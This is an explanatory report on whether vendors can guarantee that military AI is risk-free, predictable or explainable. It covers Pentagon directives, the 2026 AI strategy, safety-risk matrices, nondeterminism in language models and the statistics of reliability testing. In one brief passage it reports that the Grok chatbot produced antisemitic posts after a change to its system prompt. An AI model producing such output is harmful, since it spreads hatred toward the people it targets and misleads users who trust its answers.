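# Whether vendors can guarantee that military AI is risk-free, predictable and explainable

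## What the Pentagon asks of AI and what a guarantee would mean

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in images, steer drones, sift intelligence and help staffs plan operations, and they buy much of it from companies. In the United States the buyer is the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their products on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

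Buyers of military AI would like to hear that it is risk-free, predictable and explainable, and vendors have reason to say so. Contractors often describe their products "in whatever terms win procurement contracts", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). A guarantee is stricter than a description because it commits the vendor to a stated property under stated conditions, with a consequence for the vendor if the property does not hold. How much a vendor can guarantee depends first of all on what determines the software's behaviour.

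### How a model gets its behaviour

In a conventional program, a person writes each rule. If the code sounds an alarm when an engine passes 900 degrees, another person can find that line, read it and change it. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from data instead. For example, a hypothetical launcher detector flags missile launchers in drone images. A computer stores each image as a grid of numbers that record brightness and colour. The detector is a very long formula that combines those numbers with millions of others, called weights, to produce a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means "launcher".

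The weights start out random, so the scores are worthless at first. Engineers then train the model on thousands of images that people have labelled. For each image, a training program measures how far the score is from the right answer. A common measure of this error is the negative logarithm of the score the model gave the correct label. If a picture contains a launcher and the score is 0.20, the error is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. The program uses calculus to find which small change to each weight would reduce the error, then shifts all the weights slightly in those directions. The score for this picture might rise to 0.21 and the error fall to 1.56. After many such steps, the detector scores most of the training images correctly. This adjustment is usually called "learning". The engineers then choose a threshold, say 0.8, above which the detector raises a flag. A lower threshold catches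 more launchers but also wrongly flags more lorries.

The engineers write the training program and choose the images, but nobody writes the rule that separates a launcher from a lorry. That rule ends up spread across the weights, where no single number stands for "wheels" or "missile tube". Former Ranger platoon leader Ramos (2026) writes in *We Shot the Wrong People* that computers "process pixel arrays and compare inputs against learned statistical patterns". If the detector misses launchers under camouflage netting, there is no faulty line of code to correct. The engineers can add pictures of netting and train again, but that changes weights on which every other image also depends. Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that even small changes to the data or the training process can shift behaviour significantly and in ways that are hard to make out. Fixing one error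 can cause others, which only a new round of tests will reveal.

A language model is made by the same kind of training, applied to text. It learns to predict the next fragment of a word from everything that came before, and it writes answers by adding one predicted fragment after another. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good responses. Most products choose among the likely continuations partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The company also places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation, and it can edit them to change the model's behaviour without changing the model's weights. Grok, the chatbot of the company xAI, produced antisemitic posts in 2025. The AI safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf told the trade news site DefenseScoop that the cause was a system prompt that xAI's own team had updated.

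An agent is a language model run in a loop. Ordinary software passes the model's text to tools, such as a database search or a route planner, feeds the results back as new text and lets the model continue, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The model can misread something at step three and base an action on that mistake at step forty.

### From the 2020 principles to Directive 3000.09

In February 2020, the secretary of defense adopted five general principles for the Pentagon's AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They are now part of the Department of Defense's rules for weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09.

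"Traceable" means that the relevant personnel have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology and of how its developers built it, with methods, data sources and documents that an auditor can check. For the launcher detector, an inspector should be able to find out which images were used in training and who labelled them. The principle does not cover why the detector flagged a particular lorry. "Reliable" means that each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and that testing covers its safety, security and effectiveness "within those defined uses" for as long as it is in service. The principle sets no limit on the failure rate, the share of uses in which a system falls short of its specification. "Governable" means that people can detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves, which presupposes that some systems will misbehave.

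Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated, and to semi-autonomous weapons, where an operator chooses the targets and software helps to find, track or home in on them. It does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. It would therefore not cover the launcher detector on an unarmed reconnaissance drone whose pictures go to an analyst, but it would if the same weights cued targets to the operator of an armed drone, because they would then be part of a semi-autonomous weapon. Most fully autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this in cases of urgent military need.

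The directive's central aim is to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures". The phrase predates the current AI boom, and the Federation of American Scientists quoted it from the first version in 2012. In the glossary, the Department of Defense explains that minimizing means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Unintended engagements are uses of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to hit. The department adds that minimizing does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The directive does not quantify "acceptable". The under secretary for research and engineering's tasks include work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

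The directive is more concrete about testing. Weapons must go through verification, which checks that a product matches its specification, and validation, which checks that it suits its purpose. They then go through realistic trials against adversaries who adapt, and testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". Changes after the first operational trials require further testing, and the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that make new tests necessary. The testing should give "sufficient confidence", but again the directive sets no figure. Its closest requirement to explainable AI is that technologies and data sources be "explainable by relevant personnel". This requires people to be able to explain the technology they use, but does not oblige a vendor to supply a reason for every output.

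### The 2026 strategy and Memorandum 11

The tone changed in January 2026, when the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first", as a memorandum from the secretary, Pete Hegseth. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that the department must accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the fit between what a model does and what its makers and users intend. The strategy launches seven projects, including an Agent Network to develop agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The strategy also calls for new models to be in service within 30 days of their public release.

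Hegseth also ordered the department to "eliminate blockers" to data sharing, contracting, and test and evaluation, among other things. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing itself counts as a blocker, though the order could also be read as clearing obstacles out of the testers' way. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that do not come from statute. Directive 3000.09 is policy, not statute, so on its face that power could extend to it, though the strategy does not mention the directive.

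Five months later President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), or Memorandum 11. It too orders faster adoption, but it also requires national security agencies to assure that all the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines those words.

Reliability is the ability to perform as required "without failure, under given conditions". Engineers normally state it as a probability, so the definition need not demand perfection, but it does not set how much reliability is enough. Robustness means keeping up "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This is the most demanding of the four, since a detector trained on desert pictures would have to keep working in snow. The memorandum leaves others to decide which circumstances count and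 what level of performance is required. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system, so it depends on operators and equipment as much as on the model. In the same memorandum, Trump told agencies to prioritize research that makes these properties achievable, which suggests that the problem is not yet solved. The secretary and intelligence chiefs also had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI.

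Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the testing language as a departure from earlier guidance and a sign of growing caution. That is fair when compared with the administration's earlier statements, but the language is less of a change from the Pentagon's existing rules, since Directive 3000.09 already required rigorous testing of AI in weapons. Memorandum 11's requirement is broader, covering language models and office software as well as armed drones.

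It also gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and required a review every year after that. No report of a new version had appeared by early December, and Wood and Hamilton, writing on 23 September, still treated the 2023 text as the one in force. Meanwhile, the wider push for autonomy has continued. A Pentagon memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives a new headquarters for drone warfare until 1 October 2027 to reach its first operational capability. For now, vendors have to meet the testing duties of 2023, and what the update will change about them is unknown. The update could clarify how the directive applies to agents. As Just Security noted, it is unclear where an agent that proposes courses of action to a commander would fall among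 the directive's categories, which all concern weapons.

### Where "risk-free" comes from

The Pentagon asks for an acceptable level of failure, reached through testing, and a way to step in when something goes wrong. None of these documents requires AI to be risk-free, and no other Pentagon text is known to do so. DefenseScoop used the expression as a warning, putting the heading "Not risk-free" over comments by Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, on the department's 2025 deals with developers of the most advanced models.

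It would be odd to ask for more, because the people the software assists also make mistakes. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed Ramos to the same enemy position. Ramos authorised fire, which hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos tells the story to argue that a human should keep the decision to kill, but it also gives a sense of the human baseline. A detector that makes errors may still make them less often than soldiers do, or more often, and only a comparison of failure rates can settle which.

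Neither the directive nor Memorandum 11 lists "predictable" as a requirement. The closest wording is the directive's requirement that weapons "function as anticipated", which can mean several things. It could mean that the same image always produces the same score, which is easy to arrange but doesn't make the score correct. It could mean that the Pentagon knows how often the detector fails, though not which images it will get wrong. Or it could mean that an engineer can foresee what the detector will do with a kind of image that nobody has tried on it. The first meaning is the weakest, and a vendor could meet a promise of "predictable AI" in that sense by delivering only repeatable scores.

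### The case for speed and the case for assurance

The administration argues for haste because rivals are adopting AI too, commercial models improve quickly, and troops with a model that is "months or years old", in the words of the Department of War, fight with a worse tool than they could have had. The White House adds that AI can protect soldiers and "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". If so, delay also harms soldiers and civilians. A launcher detector that spends two years in testing may do well in its tests and still miss launchers that the enemy has repainted and redesigned in the meantime.

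Wood and Hamilton give stronger technical grounds for this argument. Models in the field benefit from retraining on new data from the war zone, and a full round of testing can take longer than the vendor needs to build the next version, so reviewers may always be approving an outdated model. But Wood and Hamilton do not conclude that the Pentagon should test less. They argue that cutting bureaucracy does not make learned software easier to test, and that many rules that look superfluous exist because of past accidents, some of them deadly. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, at the firms' discretion, so that review happens during development instead of after it.

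Critics fear that the Pentagon is dropping checks. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, it has "sharply curtailed" department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing harm to civilians, which makes it harder to assure that weapons with AI will work as promised. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog found that projects did not always follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). When DefenseScoop (2026) looked in January, the "AI assurance" web page of the Pentagon's AI office still read "coming soon". But in March the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, sought a system for "continuously assessing new models against mission-specific benchmarks" (Military Times, 2026, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*).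 Testing that keeps up with new releases would serve both the Pentagon and its critics.

Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment compares two risks, but the strategy estimates neither, which is the weak point in the case for speed. A race can be a good reason to accept a detector that misses one launcher in ten instead of one in fifty, but commanders still need tests to know which of the two they have received.

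### Model, system and mission

Whatever level of risk the Pentagon accepts, a vendor still has to specify what it is promising. The narrowest promise covers only a property of the model. For the launcher detector, the vendor might promise that one exact set of weights will flag at least 95 of every 100 launchers in daylight images taken by a named camera from a named range of heights. The vendor built the model and controls everything in this promise except the images, though it can specify what kind the promise covers.

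A promise about the performance of the whole system is broader, because it covers the drone, its camera, the radio link, the screen and the operator. Suppose that the detector flags 95% of launchers, the link delivers 90% of those flags in time, and operators respond correctly to 90% of the flags they receive. If these failures are independent, the system succeeds in 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 77%, of cases, although no single part does worse than 90%. In practice they are seldom independent. A storm blurs the camera and weakens the link together, so failures cluster on bad days. Most of the causes of failure that the Department of Defense lists in its directive lie outside the model, such as human error, degraded communications, jamming, decoys and tampering in the supply chain. A company that builds and integrates the whole system has some control over these causes, but one that supplies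 only the detector has none.

A vendor is even less able to guarantee the outcome of a mission, such as destroying the launchers without harming civilians. That depends on whether the intelligence was right, whether a commander chose to strike, what stood next to the launcher and whether the enemy had moved it. Even the directive's notion of an unintended engagement depends on what commanders and operators meant to hit, which no vendor can know when it signs. Someone in government therefore needs to be responsible for the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safeguards, and the White House leaves commanders and heads of agencies accountable for how they use AI.

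Memorandum 11 does not by itself make any of this a guarantee. It creates no rights enforceable in court, and its four definitions contain no figures. The only assurance it expressly calls for, "through contractual clauses or other means", is that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system on which the forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. A change like the one to Grok's system prompt could fall under such a clause. A vendor can make that commitment with some confidence because it concerns the vendor's own conduct. A commitment about what the model will do must specify the model version, the operating conditions and a number.

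## Turning a promise into a claim that can be tested

A tester cannot check the statement "our launcher detector is safe" until the vendor and the Pentagon agree on the detector's function, its operating conditions, what counts as a failure, how often failures may happen, and how confident the tests must make them that the detector stays within that limit. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that anyone debating military AI should name the particular system and its use, because an objection to one kind of system often does not apply to another. Assurances should be just as specific, because they often do not carry over between systems either.

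A rewritten promise might read: "Given daylight images of open desert, taken by camera X from 1,000 to 3,000 metres, version 4.2 flags at least 99% of missile launchers and at most 1% of other vehicles, with 95% confidence." Here, 95% confidence means that a detector worse than claimed would pass the test by luck no more than 5 times in 100.

Defining failure takes the most work. The detector may miss a launcher half hidden by a bridge, flag a burnt-out one, or flag a launcher two seconds after it has driven out of sight. Both sides need to agree how to score such cases before the test, or whoever marks the results will decide afterwards. The unit also affects how good a failure rate sounds. For a camera that takes ten images a second, one false flag in a million images means one about every 28 hours. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex (2026), in *The Department of the Air Force Mishap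 Prevention Program*, tells engineers at its test facilities that a hazard's probability is "without meaning" unless they attach it to a period of exposure. It also bars words such as "unsafe" from their descriptions of hazards.

The vendor also has to turn "explainable" into a claim that can be tested. Suppose the software outlines the part of an image that raised the score. The vendor could then claim that blanking out the outlined area drops the score below the threshold in at least 90% of flagged images. A tester can check that, but it is a much smaller claim than "explainable", and an analyst could not tell from it whether the outlined object is a launcher.

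### Severity, probability and a signature

The Pentagon already has a method for assessing whether a system is "safe". Its engineers use a standard called MIL-STD-882, and the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) is edition E. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists an amended version, Change 1 of September 2023, as current. The update was meant to bring the reduction of civilian harm into safety reviews of future weapons, according to a 2024 Pentagon briefing for the defence industry association NDIA.

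The standard defines risk as a combination of the severity and probability of a mishap. Engineers list the hazards and put each into one of four severity categories. "Catastrophic" covers mishaps that could kill or permanently disable someone, or cost $10 million or more. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. "Marginal" covers injuries that lead to lost working days, and "negligible" covers less serious injuries. They then choose a probability level for each hazard, from "frequent", for a mishap likely to happen often in the life of an item, down to "improbable", which generally means a probability of less than one in a million. The severity category and probability level together determine the risk level.

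| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose the launcher detector cues the operator of an armed drone. One hazard is that it flags a civilian lorry and the operator fires. This hazard is catastrophic because it could kill someone. If the engineers judge it remote, the risk is serious, and if they judge it improbable, the risk is medium. Retraining cannot reduce the risk to low, because the catastrophic column has no "low" entry.

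The Department of Defense reserves one further level, "eliminated", for hazards that are no longer present. "No amount of doctrine, training, warning" or protective equipment can move a hazard to this level. Taking the missile off the drone would eliminate the hazard of it firing on a lorry, but improving the detector would not. The department tells engineers to eliminate hazards where they can, so a vendor may truthfully report zero risk from a particular hazard that the design has removed. The department's method does not allow a promise of zero risk for a weapon that can still fire at the wrong thing.

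The method instead offers acceptable risk, which the standard defines as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". An official therefore decides what is acceptable, without a fixed numerical threshold. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the component acquisition executive, the senior procurement official of a military service or agency, decides whether to accept a high risk. Decisions on serious risks are made at the level of the program executive officer, who oversees a group of projects, and the project's own manager can accept medium and low risks. (In 2026 the Air Force replaced its program executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives".) A representative of the future users must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. The responsible official must sign for the residual risk before the system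 exposes people to the hazard. The vendor supplies evidence for this decision but cannot make it.

When the table is applied to weapons, killing one lorry driver and hitting a full bus both fall into its top category, catastrophic. The official who signs therefore needs to know more than the risk level.

The Department of Defense concedes that the probability of a software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be worked out from past records. Engineers therefore rate how much control the software has and combine that rating with the severity of a possible mishap to decide how much checking the software needs. If the detector could fire the drone's missile before anyone could intervene, they would have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code and run in-depth safety tests. If it only informed an operator who had other evidence and did not need to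 act on the detector's output to avoid a mishap, they could leave out the analysis of design and code. A project can skip some of the strictest work, but its manager must then record the software's contribution as a high risk and either fund the missing work or prepare a case for someone to accept that risk.

Reading a learned detector's code reveals little about how it will behave, because that depends on its weights. Counting its errors, however, is easier than for most software, because it makes the same kind of judgement on thousands of separate images, and people can label those images and score the results. An official can therefore learn a good deal from a measured failure rate, as long as the test images resemble those the detector will process in use.

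The Arnold centre's local rules cover its own test facilities, not weapons, but they show two further consequences. Staff must reassess and accept risks again whenever a system changes. If the Pentagon did the same for AI, every retrained version of the detector would need a new signature. That would be hard to do while fielding new models within 30 days of their release. The centre also estimates the rate of human error in safety-critical work at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. If a person is the main safeguard, its engineers may not rate a mishap as less likely than level C, which is "occasional" in the Pentagon's standard. A catastrophic hazard at that level is a high risk, so having a human check every flag would not reduce the lorry hazard to medium risk.

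### Three meanings of "predictable"

Each meaning of "predictable", whether repeatable outputs, a known failure rate or foresight about untried situations, needs its own evidence.

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even without the deliberate randomness in their choice of words. A setting called temperature controls that randomness, and at zero the software always takes the top-scoring token, a word or fragment of a word. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He and colleagues report giving a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and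 8 as New York City.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server running a language model processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects how it groups its additions. The scores for one user's next word can therefore shift very slightly when more people are using the server. If two words are almost tied, that shift is enough to swap their ranking, and all the text that follows may differ.

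He and colleagues rewrote the relevant routines so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 answers then came out the same. The new routines were slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after some tuning. The guarantee is also limited, because a different graphics chip or software version may still change the result.

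Developers of widely used server software have since added repeatable modes, but these do not always work. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the raw scores bit for bit while varying how the server batched, split and reused its work. Three of four production configurations matched every time with one small model, Llama3.1-8B, but all four showed mismatches in every type of test with another, Gemma3-4B. They then built a server that they mathematically proved to be repeatable, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes exact repeatability as a "tractable engineering problem", which seems right for language models. For models that generate images, *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports no fix that anyone has evaluated.

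A vendor can therefore guarantee repeatability for a fixed model, chip and software version. This is useful after an accident, because investigators could rerun the same input and see the same output, whatever else the server was doing at the time. But as Qin and colleagues point out, a repeatable system can still produce the wrong output.

Testers can measure a detector's failure rate by running it on labelled images and counting its errors. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, call the aim "justified confidence", meaning trust based on documented tests and an understanding of how the system fails. They consider complete confidence impossible. They add that whether a 5% error rate is tolerable depends on whether the system controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations.

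A promise to predict how a system will behave in untested conditions is harder to turn into a testable claim. The detector has no written rule that an engineer could consult, so the only way to learn how it handles launchers in snow is to test it on launchers in snow. That test doesn't show how it will perform in fog. Memorandum 11's demand for robustness outside intended operating conditions has the same problem. A vendor can commit to a list of extra conditions and a rate for each, but not to a rate for conditions missing from the list.

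### What 99% means when launchers are rare

Even a well-measured failure rate can mislead a commander. Suppose the detector meets the claim exactly, finding 99% of launchers and wrongly flagging 1% of other vehicles. A drone surveys a region with 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. The detector flags 99 launchers, along with 999 of the other 99,900 vehicles. Only 99 of its 1,098 flags, or 9%, are correct.

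The detector is working as specified, but ordinary vehicles outnumber launchers by 999 to 1, so a 1% error rate among them produces more flags than a 99% success rate among launchers. If *p* is the share of vehicles that are launchers, the share of flags that are right is 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)). This is 0.09 with one launcher per thousand vehicles and 0.92 with one in ten. For half the flags to be right in the original region, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary vehicle in a thousand, instead of one in a hundred.

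This detector may still be a great help to an analyst, since it cuts 100,000 vehicles to 1,098 and misses only one launcher. A weapon that fired at every flag would hit about ten wrong vehicles for each launcher. The vendor can promise the 99% detection rate and the 1% false-alarm rate under stated conditions, but not the share of flags that will be correct, because that depends on how many launchers the enemy has deployed and how many lorries are around them.

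### Figures that flatter

The same detector would look much better in a demonstration with 1,000 launchers and 1,000 lorries. It would raise 990 correct flags and 10 false ones, so 99% of its flags would be right. The vendor could also quote accuracy, the share of all vehicles that the detector sorts correctly. In the region with 100 launchers, its accuracy would be 99%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. A detection rate can also mislead on its own, since a program that flags every vehicle finds every launcher.

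An overall average can also hide poor performance in some conditions. If the detector finds 99% of launchers by day and 50% by night, and 90% of the test images were taken by day, its overall detection rate is 94%. A unit that works at night would have a detector that misses half the launchers.

*Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026) describes two invented cases about radar that detects small drones. In one, a start-up wins a tender with the best performance figures, from tests in urban and rural areas. It does not disclose that it trained and tested its model only on fixed-wing drones, and the radar fails to detect an attacker's rotary-wing drone. In the other, an armed force demands at least 85% accuracy. The manufacturer reports a figure that meets this requirement, but it used only fair-weather data, and an employee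 manipulated the figure. The manufacturer also refuses to tell the force how it developed the model, citing trade secrets. The radar then malfunctions in a hailstorm and triggers too early, and the base is lost.

Janssens and Middeldorp want vendors to register the design of their studies in advance, including the choice of data and later updates. They think this would have prevented the failure in the first case. It would certainly have put the gap on record, but a buyer who had only faced fixed-wing drones might have read "fixed-wing" in the document and seen nothing wrong. Registration works best if the buyer first writes down its own operating conditions and can then compare them with the registered design. In the second case, the buyer had not specified the weather, so the manufacturer could meet the 85% threshold with fair-weather data.

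### Why "lawful target" resists specification

Commanders want to strike lawful targets, and a launcher is not always one. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An image doesn't show much of this. The launcher may be in a museum, or friendly troops may have captured it yesterday, and the bakery van next to it may be carrying ammunition. Because two identical images can need opposite answers, no set of labelled images can teach a system to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, or test whether it can. An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive, which depends on who is nearby and how much the strike would achieve.

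Janssens and Middeldorp warn against requiring proof that a model can tell civilian from military objects by itself. They write that such a requirement gives "a false sense of adhering to" the law and can block useful inventions. The first objection holds even if the loss of inventions matters little to the reader. The people who plan and order the strike still have the duty to distinguish, and the model's output is one of several pieces of evidence they should weigh.

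Some parts of the law can be turned into testable claims. Browne and Bailey give the example of a loitering munition, a weapon that circles until it finds a target, which must respect no-strike zones. If a zone is defined as a set of coordinates, a tester can check whether the weapon attacks inside it. The vendor can promise to enforce the list of zones it receives, but only the people who maintain the list can make sure it includes a school that opened last month.

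## How many tests a failure-rate claim needs

The promise for the launcher detector was that it misses at most 1% of launchers, with 95% confidence. To check this, a tester shows the detector a number of launchers and counts the misses. If the detector misses a share *p* of all launchers, it finds any one of them with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, it finds *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants a detector that only just breaks the claim to have at most a 5% chance of such a run. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

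*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.01 the answer is 298.07, so the detector must find 299 launchers without a miss. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it means that a claim ten times stricter needs about ten times as many tests.

A tester can allow one miss and still support the claim, but doing so takes more tests. A bad detector can then pass with either no misses or exactly one, so its chance of passing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Bringing that down to 5% takes a larger *n* than when no misses are allowed.

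| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Tests needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

The shortest test often fails good detectors, so a vendor confident in its detector should prefer the longer one. A detector that misses only 1 launcher in 1,000, ten times better than claimed, has a 26% chance of missing at least one of 299 launchers and failing the shortest test. In the test with 628 launchers and up to two misses allowed, the same detector passes 97% of the time, while a detector that misses 1 in 100 still passes only 5% of the time.

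The vendor and buyer must agree on the number of permitted misses and the number of attempts before testing starts. Suppose a vendor can retake the 299-launcher test with fresh images whenever the detector fails. A detector that misses 1 launcher in 100 has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, and a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. A buyer who hears only about the pass will draw the wrong conclusion.

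### What counts as one test

A drone that circles a launcher for five minutes, taking ten images a second, collects 3,000 images. They may provide little more evidence than one test, because whatever hides the launcher in the first image probably hides it in the next. When failures come in clumps, a long run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability, because the tests may have missed the clumps. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this by adding a second unknown to the calculation, the probability that a system fails again right after it has failed.

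The calculation also assumes that the test images are a random sample of what the detector will see in use, and such a sample is hard to collect before a war has started. It also assumes that the images are labeled correctly. If the labelers make one mistake in 1,000 images, their mistakes will outnumber those of a detector that fails once in 10,000.

False alarms need a separate test, with at least 299 ordinary vehicles for the 1% claim. Field records often don't distinguish false alarms from missed detections. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied what an assessor can conclude from a log that shows when a self-driving car's software failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They found that even an assessor who tries to read such a log cautiously can reach "dangerously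 optimistic conclusions". They also point out that if a car brakes and nothing happens, that does not show it needed to brake. The problem is worse for weapons, because a strike can destroy the evidence of what the target was.

The number of launchers also limits testing. A computer that checks 100 images a second could check 3 million in about eight hours, but no army has 3 million launchers to photograph. The tester would have to photograph the same launchers repeatedly in different places, weather and light, and each repeat would add less evidence than a photograph of a new launcher.

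### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Civil aviation often demands fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In 1993, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculated how much testing a similar rate would require in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission runs for an average of about 10 billion hours before it fails. To see one failure, a tester would expect to wait 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

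Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different method. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. In their model, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of 1,000 more is one in two, and the chance of 10,000 more is one in eleven. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the observer would first have to see the program run for a billion hours without one.

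The best-known calculation of this kind concerns self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND, uses the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more dangerous than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

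Some products can cover such a distance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had driven more than 20 million miles by 2020, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), and it passed 100 million miles without a human driver in 2025. Taxis gather this evidence in ordinary service, but an armed drone meets hardly any enemy launchers in peacetime, so its test record grows only when someone pays for trials.

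Military buyers rarely need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, though. Littlewood and Strigini noted that armed forces often set lower safety requirements than civil users do, because a simpler and safer design may be easier for an enemy to defeat. An ordinary test programme can demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 100, and demonstrating 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 successful tests. Such rates become a problem when a system makes many decisions. A camera that takes ten images a second and falsely flags only one image in a million still raises a false alarm about every 28 hours.

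### Simulation, prior evidence and faster tests

Vendors have three answers to these numbers. One is to test in simulation, where launchers cost nothing. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, about 500 times the distance it had driven on real roads. The Pentagon is also investing in simulation. Ender's Foundry, one of the seven projects in the Department of War's strategy, is meant to speed up simulation with AI.

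A simulated test measures how often the detector fails on simulated images. The real failure rate can be higher by as much as the share of cases in which the detector succeeds on the simulated image but fails on the real one. To show that this share is below 1 in 10,000, the tester would need 29,956 real images, each with a simulated twin, and no such mismatches, which is as many real tests as the simulation was supposed to save. Simulation is still a cheap way to find failures, but it gives much stronger evidence that a failure exists than that failures are rare.

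Prior evidence can reduce the count, and the arithmetic shows how. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recalculates RAND's mileage with a method called conservative Bayesian inference and gets 69 million miles instead of 275 million. The method starts from the assessor's confidence, before any testing, that the system is far better than the claim requires. It then assumes the worst about the remaining doubt, namely that the true failure rate lies just above the claimed limit. If the initial confidence is *θ*, then after *n* tests without a failure it has risen to about

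*θ* / (*θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ).

An assessor who starts out 90% confident reaches 95% after about 0.75/*p* tests, a quarter of the usual number. For a claim of 1 in 10,000, that means about 7,500 launchers instead of 29,956. But an assessor who starts at 50% still needs about 29,400, and one who starts at 95% needs no tests. The reduction comes entirely from the initial confidence, so the vendor has to justify that figure.

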